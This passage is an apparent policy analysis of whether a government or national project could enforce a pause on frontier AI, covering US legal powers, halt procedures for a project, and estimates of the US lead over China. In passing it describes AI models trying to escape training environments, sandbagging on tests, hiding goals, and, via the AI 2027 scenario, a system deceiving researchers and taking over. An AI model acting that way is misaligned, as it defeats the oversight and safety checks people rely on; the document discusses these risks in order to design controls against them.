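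After OpenAI's agents attacked a company in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, and METR, an organization that tests AI models, published an independent investigation. A classified project might have kept both reports secret, although the attacked company would still have noticed. Public reports like these give outsiders a reason to demand a pause. In a secret project, only employees with security clearances could argue for one, and their careers would depend on the officials they were trying to persuade.

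In the Armstrong model, the safest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A project that hides its progress from a rival can still measure that progress itself, so secrecy doesn't create this ignorance. In the example above, when two hostile projects each know their own capability, hiding it from each other raises the risk slightly, from 63% to 65%. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to agree to slow down.

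### Who could tell the project to stop

Regulators, courts, customers and competitors can all penalize a reckless company. Hadshar and Davidson argue that competition gives companies some reason to publish safety research, scrutinize each other's systems and build safer products, as long as customers want those products and can tell which ones are safe. A single project would lose these incentives. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but Hadshar and Davidson expect such rules to be easier to abandon than market pressure is to escape. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

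The rest of the case is inference. If the defence department built the models, the developers and the NSA director who selects models for testing would both work for the president. People can sue a company, but few could sue over a classified program they knew nothing about. Congress would still control the money, but members who had voted for the project in order to win a race might not want to use that power to slow it down.

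A shortage of independent checks could also make a pause easier. Companies can pause together only if their chief executives agree, while a president could stop a national project with one order and would face little resistance. Barnett and Scher similarly write that merging the developers might simplify later efforts to slow or halt domestic AI development, because fewer organizations would have to cooperate. But the shortage of checks would also make it hard to force a pause on a president who did not want one.

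### Forethought's tentative verdict

Racing is only part of Hadshar and Davidson's case against centralizing Western AI development. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitors, would work closely with the US government, and could keep its best systems to itself. If someone gave its models secret loyalties, there would be fewer outside experts who might discover it. They think this would raise the risk of a coup and perhaps of a permanent dictatorship.

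They are much less sure about racing. Western companies would race each other less, though perhaps not much less, because teams inside one project might still compete and regulation could have reduced racing among the companies anyway. They find the overall effect on racing with China unclear, but their best guess is that the race would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights.

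A single project could be more or less secure than separate companies. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier. If it grew large enough, it could also have more employees and buildings for spies to target than the separate companies would have.

Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and list several ways it could be wrong. Regulators might fail to control racing among companies. China might lack the chips to respond, in which case centralizing would lengthen the American lead and reduce racing. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, and say many others put it higher. People with higher estimates might care more about the extra months of lead and less about the concentration of power.

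They think the choice between a single project and separate companies matters less than how well either is designed. A well-designed single project might only train the basic models and test them for safety, then share slightly less advanced versions with many companies. Separate companies might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### How a national project could fail, and how it could turn

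Barnett and Scher do not prefer leaving AI to companies. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both a US national project and the current, lightly regulated system. They think a national project would reduce misuse by terrorists and criminals, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of a harmful regime becoming permanent.

They list seven ways a national project could fail, roughly in the order in which they might happen:

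1. The United States doesn't have a large enough lead, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The project leads to war or sabotage.
4. The project runs out of computing power, or its methods stop producing better AI.
5. The project builds misaligned AI and loses control of it.
6. Superintelligence doesn't give the United States a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
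7. The government fails politically, either because someone uses AI to seize power or because the public won't accept what the plan requires.

Several of these failures make a pause harder. If the lead turns out to be small, there is no time for a pause. If China is threatening sabotage, officials may want to finish before it acts. The sixth failure would undermine the reason for the project, but officials might discover it only after they had taken the risks.

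However, Barnett and Scher also describe how a national project could help people who want a pause. If its leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous, they could redirect the project to design the technology needed to enforce a halt. Much of its earlier work would still be useful, because protecting model weights, guarding secret training methods and controlling chip exports all help to keep a lead and also make a halt harder to break.

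The people running the project would need a way to recognize when it should change course. Barnett and Scher suggest deciding in advance which warning signs would trigger the change and who would have the authority to act on them, and they point out that people in power might have to give up that power. They also list things that might make a project race less, including civilian advisers, public input, cautious leaders and ordinary bureaucracy.

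Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US government would care about a safety regime once it was ahead, as Aschenbrenner assumed. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about misalignment. This is evidence about only one administration, and policy could change after an election, but a pause would depend partly on who is in office when the dangerous models arrive.

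### Companies race too

The usual reply to the critics is that companies already race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes them as competing "in a furious race" that could lead them to sacrifice safety. Fear of antitrust law (the rules against competitors colluding) may also discourage them from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded. Companies merged into one project would not have this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that companies are less secure than states and lack the legitimacy to make decisions that affect all of humanity.

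Companies also help create the rivalry with China that critics fear a state project would intensify. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have tied requests for lighter rules to that rivalry. Anthropic, for example, urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that failing to meet the industry's energy needs would endanger American technological leadership. Rendall and colleagues also say that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race. Leaving AI to companies therefore doesn't avoid national rivalry.

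Governments may also care about harms that companies ignore. A company whose AI causes a catastrophe can lose only what it owns, and the public bears the rest of the damage. A government has to answer for much more of that damage. In the exchange about nationalizing AI, the person who proposed nationalization says that governments are generally more inclined than companies to care about such harms, and that their present problem is "ignorance, not indifference". If so, hiring the companies' safety researchers might fix much of that problem.

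The Armstrong model assumes that every team counts a disaster as a total loss. Suppose instead that the five companies overlook some of the public harm and feel only three-quarters of the loss, while the two governments feel all of it. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the companies then cut their safety by a quarter, and their chance of disaster rises from 33% to 50%. The governments stay at 44%, so this fairly small difference is enough to reverse the result and make the two hostile projects safer than the five less hostile companies.

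The participant who warned about hostile racing between nations partly accepts this reply. He agrees that governments have better reasons to protect their populations, and thinks they might one day match the companies' expertise. But he says the US government's loudest message about AI is that it wants to stay ahead of China, while the companies at least talk about benefiting the public. He adds that the government could spend far more than any company. At the time of the exchange, it spent about $6 trillion a year, against about $0.2 trillion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A government indifferent to the risks could use that money to go faster than any company could afford to.

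## The case that only a government can make a pause hold

A company that pauses alone does not stop its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one American company leads a second by two months, a third by four, and the nearest Chinese company by seven. The leader finds a fault in its newest model that will take five months to fix. If it pauses by itself, the second company passes it after two months and the third after four, and either may build a system with the same fault without noticing. If all three pause, their order stays the same and the leader is still two months ahead of the Chinese company. Every company might prefer this outcome, but none can bring it about alone, and people who want governments to enforce pauses think that only a state can.

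### Why a voluntary pause breaks down

If the companies promised each other to stop training, each would have to trust the others, because training happens inside data centres that rivals cannot inspect. Any company that had not made the promise could carry on and overtake them all.

Competition already weakens companies' promises about their own models. Most leading developers have published risk thresholds at which they would add safeguards or stop work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a company may release a model that crosses its own threshold because competitors may release a similar one anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that in 2025 Anthropic's policy openly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it.

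A joint promise might also be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that lawyers could treat an agreed slowdown as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such deals. A separate law gives some joint research partial protection. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

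Some antitrust experts think the companies exaggerate the antitrust obstacle. When Amodei asked for a waiver, they replied that existing doctrines already allow rivals to coordinate against catastrophic risk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. But a pause would require companies to agree to delay their products, not just compare test results, and a court would be most likely to question the agreement to delay.

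A government could remove much of this doubt. The Defense Production Act lets it set up voluntary agreements with private industry, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) notes, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but the section on voluntary agreements does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). However, Congress wrote that section to support military preparedness and increase production, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to produce less.

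### Theft and treaties

A pause also makes theft more damaging. The leader's best model stays the same for months, so a rival that steals its weights has the most advanced system and can improve it while the leader waits. Aschenbrenner thought only a government project could prevent this. CSET thinks the government could help without running the companies. The NSA could work with the Commerce Department's testing centre on stronger protection and share what it knows about attackers, except for intelligence too sensitive to pass on.

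Work on protecting model weights from foreign states would have to begin long before a pause. CSET thinks that even developing the option to protect some weights from a foreign state could take years, because it is hard to guard a model that large numbers of strangers are using. A pause could make protection a little easier, since a company that withdraws its most dangerous model from public use has fewer points of access to defend.

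Security can preserve a seven-month lead but can't extend it to seven years. A pause longer than the lead needs the rival to stop too, and only a government can negotiate that with Beijing and bind every developer on its own territory to the result. Each side would then want proof that the other was complying. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much the same from outside as one running permitted software.

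*Safety Features* suggests that one of the Energy Department's national laboratories should study how to check compliance with an AI agreement. Its researchers could investigate whether energy use reveals a large training run, whether remote sensing can find undeclared data centres, and whether chips could contain mechanisms that enforce limits. The laboratory would be separate from the main AGI project and its work would be less secret, so its staff would need less strict security clearances and could collaborate with foreign researchers. Without this research, political leaders might become willing to sign an agreement before anyone has a reliable way to check it.

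### What American law allows

No federal law clearly lets the US government order a company to stop a training run. Several laws come close, and the Defense Production Act comes closest. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, examined it after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it in a dispute over military use of the company's models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes four powers:

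- **Priority.** The government can put its own orders first, as the Commission wanted it to do for an AGI program. Officials use this power regularly.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a company to accept and carry out a contract. Whether this covers a product the company does not already make is unclear, and by default the regulations let the company refuse.
- **Allocation.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.
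- **Information.** The government can require companies to report what they are doing.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied only on the government's power to gather information. Companies had to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 basic calculations, how they would reduce its dangers, and what their safety tests had found. The order did not require particular tests, and a company that reported an alarming result could legally continue training. Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

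The allocation power could produce a pause indirectly. If a company were training a model on 200,000 chips and the government assigned most of them to defence work, the run would stop for lack of chips, without any order to stop it. *Safety Features* argues that a government project could in effect ban large training runs this way, by monopolizing the computing power that other companies need.

Courts might not allow a president to order a pause. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. The government would also have to argue that stopping AI development promotes national defence, which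 would be difficult for officials who had spent years arguing the opposite.

A pause that depended on the act could also end because Congress failed to renew it in time. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill in Congress proposed to extend them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records that the powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

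#### Taking a company and stopping one

The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Without it, a president cannot easily seize property. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a planned strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress.

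Even with that authority, the government would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", normally the market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can also be property, so the government might have to pay for a laboratory's training methods as well as its buildings and chips.

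Ordering a company to stop temporarily would probably cost the government much less than buying it. The company would keep its property, and courts would usually weigh its losses, its reasonable expectations and the purpose of the order before deciding whether the government owed it compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI company could argue that its models lose value faster than land does, but the case suggests that Congress could authorize a pause of several months without first finding the money to buy the industry.

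#### Controlling who can use a model

The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 show how far officials can stretch an existing law. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

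Export controls cannot easily stop training, because they restrict who can access a technology. A control on model weights would shut out Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. That would slow the company down, but Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that it might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A slowdown that also removed those researchers would not be a useful pause.

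The Atlantic reported in the spring of 2026 that the administration had explored several legal ways to direct or commandeer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The magazine, which spoke to about a dozen former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, described possibilities ranging from full nationalization to public-utility-style regulation, according to a summary in Claw Times. Utility-style regulation would suit a pause well because a regulator could require approval before a company started a large training run, just as utilities often need approval before they build a power plant. But Congress would have to create that regulator.

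### How to build a project that can stop

Under full nationalization, the government would not have to order private companies to stop, because it would run the training itself. Altman said in 2026 that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought it unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Such a project would need people who could recognize danger, the authority to halt, and rules that made it hard to resume too soon.

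In *Safety Features*, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but describes in detail how one could be made able to stop. Its advantage over competing companies would be a single set of thresholds for halting work, which no domestic rival could undercut. The procedure begins with the technical staff, who would probably be the first to see a problem:

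1. A researcher notices, for example, that a model is trying to break out of its training environment. Even a junior researcher can ask for an immediate halt.
2. One designated person carries out the request. That person does not interact with the model, which might otherwise manipulate them into refusing.
3. Within about an hour, the researcher sends a written justification to the teams that check compliance and estimate risk.
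4. If they find the concern credible, it goes within several more hours to a board of experts and a senior official. The board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

The model for this is Toyota's production line, where any worker who suspects a defect can pull a cord to stop the line. The president could also order a halt to the project. But the data centres would be cut off from outside networks for security, so the president could not switch them off remotely and would have to rely on the person designated to carry out a halt. If that person hesitated, the order could fail.

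A researcher who can pause the project might also use that power to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would reduce this danger. Staff could instead submit pause requests for others to review, but that could be too slow if a model became uncontrollable very quickly.

Emergency halts only deal with dangers that somebody has noticed. The project would therefore also have to stop before and after the main training run, before staff start using the model, and whenever they want to give it more access. At each point, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. More than a simple majority of the board would have to approve it.

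This rule makes stopping the default. If a five-member board needed four votes to continue, two worried members could block the next training run, but under a simple majority it would take three. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the board's size or the required majority, though both affect how easily the board could stop a run. She says that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

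The evidence in a safety case could be wrong. A model might recognize that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, or hide its goals until it has more access. The project would also need tests for extreme dangers, such as whether a model could guide an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. Many existing tests measure much weaker abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a failure to develop good enough tests should also be a reason to pause.

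The board could fail even if the tests worked. She wants Congress to give it binding authority and fill it with civilian experts on catastrophic AI risk. But researchers disagree about who counts as an expert, and most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic concepts in the field. She suggests choosing members much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, where the president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In June 2025 Trump fired one of those commissioners. A president who wanted the AGI project to continue might also fire a board member who voted to stop it.

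Her remaining features would help the board get honest information and prepare for a crisis, but they have weaknesses of their own:

- An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe. Keeping them apart from the people who run the project would stop those people from adjusting the estimates to suit their plans. But there is no established way to make such estimates, so officials could dismiss an alarming number as guesswork.
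- Staff could object to a decision through a representative who kept their names secret. Similar channels exist in several government agencies, but fear of retaliation has often kept people from using them.
- A geopolitics division would track rival countries and plan for crises such as stolen weights or threats of war. It could prepare the diplomacy that a pause would need, but it would also produce the reports about Chinese progress that make officials reluctant to pause.
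- The board would set limits on what AI systems could do in the project's own research. These limits would be hardest to keep when they mattered most, because AI researchers would be most useful when the project was trying to stay ahead.

### A committee with two months to spare

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues, imagines officials facing this choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to do most of its research. In autumn 2027, its safety researchers find inconclusive evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Somebody leaks their findings, the public is outraged, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee the work. A Chinese company is about two months behind.

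The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 at full speed, and the story has two endings. In one, the members vote to continue with only superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity eventually loses control and dies out. In the other, they vote to slow down. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and replace it with systems that are easier to monitor. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, which can then work more carefully without losing its lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the first ending as AI "harvesting" human brains and the second as AI supporting a democratic revolution that spreads across the solar system.

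The scenario shows how a state could lengthen a pause and why it might choose not to pause. Government authority gives the committee control over the leading developer and, in the slower ending, the computing power it needs to stay ahead. But the committee has the same authority, evidence and lead in both endings, and only its vote differs. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, continuing would have required more than a simple majority, so a closely divided committee would have had to stop.

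Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote both endings, so the story is not evidence of how a real committee would vote. Their slower ending also depends on several assumptions. The leak has to happen, or the public would not know there was anything to oversee. A few months have to be enough to make the replacement systems safe, which they admit is optimistic. China must not attack while the Americans slow down, and the courts must accept a use of the allocation power far beyond anything since the Korean War.

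### A power to stop could become a power to continue

A government that can order a pause can also forbid one. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he had controlled a national project then, its researchers would have kept working regardless of what they had found.

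Under existing law, the government can discourage a pause more easily than it can impose one. Antitrust officials can sue companies that agree to slow down together, but no agency has clear authority to order a slowdown. The Pentagon could use priority orders to keep a company's computers busy with military work, though its legal position would be weaker if it tried to make a company build a more dangerous model. According to AP, Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, says the government has never used the Defense Production Act to force a company to make something it considers unsafe.

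Officials would also struggle to make researchers do their best work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, imagines the government forcing a company to remove a model's safeguards. The staff work less hard, senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. But that would not be a pause either, because the company's rivals would take its place and continue developing AI.

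Supporters of state-enforced pauses can answer that Congress could let a regulator refuse permission for a training run without letting it order one. Companies would then remain free to stop earlier than the regulator required. In June 2026, Amodei proposed something similar for releases, arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found too dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

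The export controls later that month show why that protection matters. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with comparable hacking abilities. If officials stop one company and leave its competitors alone, they recreate the problem that state enforcement is supposed to solve.

The two powers would be harder to separate inside a national project. Once the government had absorbed the companies, there would be no other American frontier developer that could stop on its own initiative. The project's rules could make halting easier than continuing, but a president or Congress determined to win could change the rules or replace the people who applied them.

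The coordination argument therefore supports a regulator more strongly than a merger. In the three-company example, a regulator could order all three to stop for five months without merging them, and the lead over China would be as long as under a single project. If the regulator refused to act, the leading company could still pause for the two months its own lead allowed.

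## How large the American lead is and how government control would change it

A state that can stop every company on its territory can pause for about as long as its lead over foreign rivals lasts. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead over China at between about six weeks and about ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the researchers used.

### Measuring the gap

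ChinaTalk's estimate that China is six to seven months behind comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score for each model. Epoch then compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has warned that the gap may be widening because American companies have so many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

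The lead also looks longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimated each task's difficulty and each model's capability from which models solved which tasks, then compared the Chinese models with the American trend. On the tests that DeepSeek had reported itself, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were not public.

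Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026). Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks their developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

The lead seemed to shrink over the summer. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed it only a month and a half behind on an index that heavily weights short coding tasks and AI agents. On Epoch's broader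 scale it was about five months behind. In September Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a campaigner for open models, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The smallest-sounding figure comes from Stanford University's annual AI report, which put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The best American model then scored 1,503 on a popular leaderboard, and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. But a difference in scores doesn't show how long the weaker model's developer would need to catch up, so it is of little use in assessing a pause.

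By November the gap may have been growing again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months as American restrictions took effect.

An average can also hide the capabilities that would make someone want to pause. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts,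 so it was much less reliable than the American models but not entirely incapable of the attack.

Most of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A pause depends on how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current level, which can be longer if the leader has just jumped ahead. Anthropic launched its powerful Mythos Preview model in April, and scaling01 estimates that Moonshot, on its recent trend, would match it in late December, 8.6 months later. The same analysis puts K3 about five months behind by the usual measure.

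A lead of 6.5 months is a reasonable figure to calculate with, but four months and nine months are both plausible.

### How much China gains by following

The more Chinese companies gain from fast-following, the more they would slow down if American companies stopped. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate this gain, and ChinaTalk reports its reasoning. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

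IFP then estimated that China recovers about 6.5 months of this lead, or half, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The estimate draws on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) compares this gain to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so by these numbers each doubling is worth a little over three months. At that rate, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose only about three months of a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that limiting the companies' computing power, one way to slow AI down, would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

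ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same or even widen. But this would not be a pause, because American companies would keep building more capable models in the meantime.

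ChinaTalk suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from fast-following, because distillation is only one form of it. A company that is a few months behind can also buy older training data and practice environments for a fraction of the original price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast-following.

Others doubt that China depends on American models this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese experts could write much of the same training data themselves. Companies copy models because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people, and the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point. The largest gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter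 for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven and largest in areas where a company has no full training process of its own.

Events in late 2026 offer a partial test, because American companies have made copying their models much harder. Anthropic says its new defences cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

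One late model is weak evidence, and the defences have gaps. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Anthropic's Claude through overseas proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning is less useful in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because customers can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes.

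### How long a pause could last

A simple formula gives the longest pause a leader could take without giving up its lead:

T = (L − m) / r

- T is the longest pause, in months.
- L is the lead, in months.
- m is the margin, the part of the lead that the leader insists on keeping.
- r is the rival's speed while the leader stands still, divided by its normal speed.

With a lead of 6.5 months and a margin of one month, the leader can give up 5.5 months of its lead. If the rival continues at its normal speed (r = 1), the pause can last 5.5 months. If the rival slows to half speed (r = 0.5), it can last 11 months. If the rival speeds up by half (r = 1.5), it can last only about 3.7 months. These values of r are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would move if American ones stopped.

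ChinaTalk's estimates give some reason to consider r = 0.5. If China would be 13 months behind without help from American work, it would need about 13 months to reach the present American level by itself, instead of 6.5. But during a pause, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models American companies had already put on sale, so they would probably start at close to their normal speed and slow down as they ran out of things to copy.

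Followers would find it harder to overtake the leader than to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that training on a rival's outputs or reusing its innovations mainly helps a company catch up. To overtake, the company has to improve its own algorithms and data faster than rivals who have more computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never passes it. If this is right, a leader that used up nearly all its lead would be in less danger than the formula suggests, and it could accept a small margin.

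There is also reason to expect r to be above one. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, cites a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If AI systems are starting to speed up AI research, each model that a Chinese company builds with American help will let it build the next one faster. A pause that began during an intelligence explosion might therefore be much shorter than one that began before it.

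How large a lead is enough is a political choice, and officials seem to have no idea what the answer should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States needed to get further ahead before it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

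Qian thinks officials judge the lead partly by things that hardly affect it. For example, China looks like a dangerous competitor because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use that electricity to build frontier models without advanced chips and memory, and it is short of both. Chinese companies have also gained little from the country's supposed advantage in data, because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content and the big Chinese platforms don't share their data.

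If officials want to keep a six-month margin, a lead of 6.5 months leaves them two weeks for a pause. If they raise the margin every time the lead grows, no lead will ever be long enough. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks said when he was the White House's AI adviser that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Taken literally, that makes the margin equal to the whole lead and leaves no time for a pause.

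### A company that might stop and a state that might not

The formula also shows how reluctant a state could be and still pause for longer than a company. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and wants to keep a one-month margin can pause for one month if the rival works at its normal speed. A state that binds every American company can pause for 5.5 months if it has a 6.5-month lead over China and keeps the same margin.

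The expected length of a pause is the longest possible pause multiplied by the chance that those in charge will take it. Suppose a company could pause for one month and its managers would do so in half of the cases where a model alarmed them. Their expected pause would be half a month. Government officials who could pause for 5.5 months would reach the same expected length if they stopped in about 9% of those cases. In general, government control gives a longer expected pause if officials are more than about 18% as likely to stop as the managers are, because one month is about 18% of 5.5 months.

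This threshold is low, but it rises quickly if the state's lead shrinks or its officials want a larger margin. The table uses illustrative numbers, keeping the company's possible pause at one month and varying the figures for the state.

| Situation for the state | Lead | Margin | r | Longest pause | Willingness needed, compared with the managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | 6.5 months | 1 month | 1 | 5.5 months | 18% |
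| Chinese companies slow to half speed | 6.5 months | 1 month | 0.5 | 11 months | 9% |
| Chinese companies speed up by half | 6.5 months | 1 month | 1.5 | 3.7 months | 27% |
| A disruptive takeover shortens the lead | 4 months | 1 month | 1 | 3 months | 33% |
| Officials insist on a larger margin | 6.5 months | 4 months | 1 | 2.5 months | 40% |
| Shorter lead, larger margin and faster rival | 4 months | 3 months | 1.5 | 0.7 months | 150% |

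In the last row, the state could not pause for as long as the company could, so the officials would have to be more willing to stop than the managers.

The comparison leaves out the state's ability to stop the whole industry at once. A month of that is worth more than a month in which one company stops while its American competitors keep going.

The calculation also omits points that favour the company. It assumes that officials who decide to pause will use all the time they have. If they would only ever stop for one month, they would have to be as willing to pause as the company's managers to achieve the same result. A company can pause for longer than its lead if its managers are frightened enough to risk losing first place, as OpenAI's were in 2026. Officials may find it much harder to take that risk when the rival is China.

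The calculation also treats every month as equally useful. If researchers need four months to find and fix a serious fault, a 5.5-month pause is worth far more than 5.5 times a one-month pause. If they can do the most important tests in the first few weeks, it is worth less than 5.5 times as much.

### What a national project would do to the lead

The basic case assumes that the state leaves the companies as they are and only gains the power to stop them. A national project would reorganize them, which could lengthen or shorten the American lead.

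Computing power is the main reason to expect a longer lead. If each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months, merging three equally large companies would eventually put the combined project about five months further ahead. This estimate is generous because the companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and the project would have to either cut those customers off or do without those chips.

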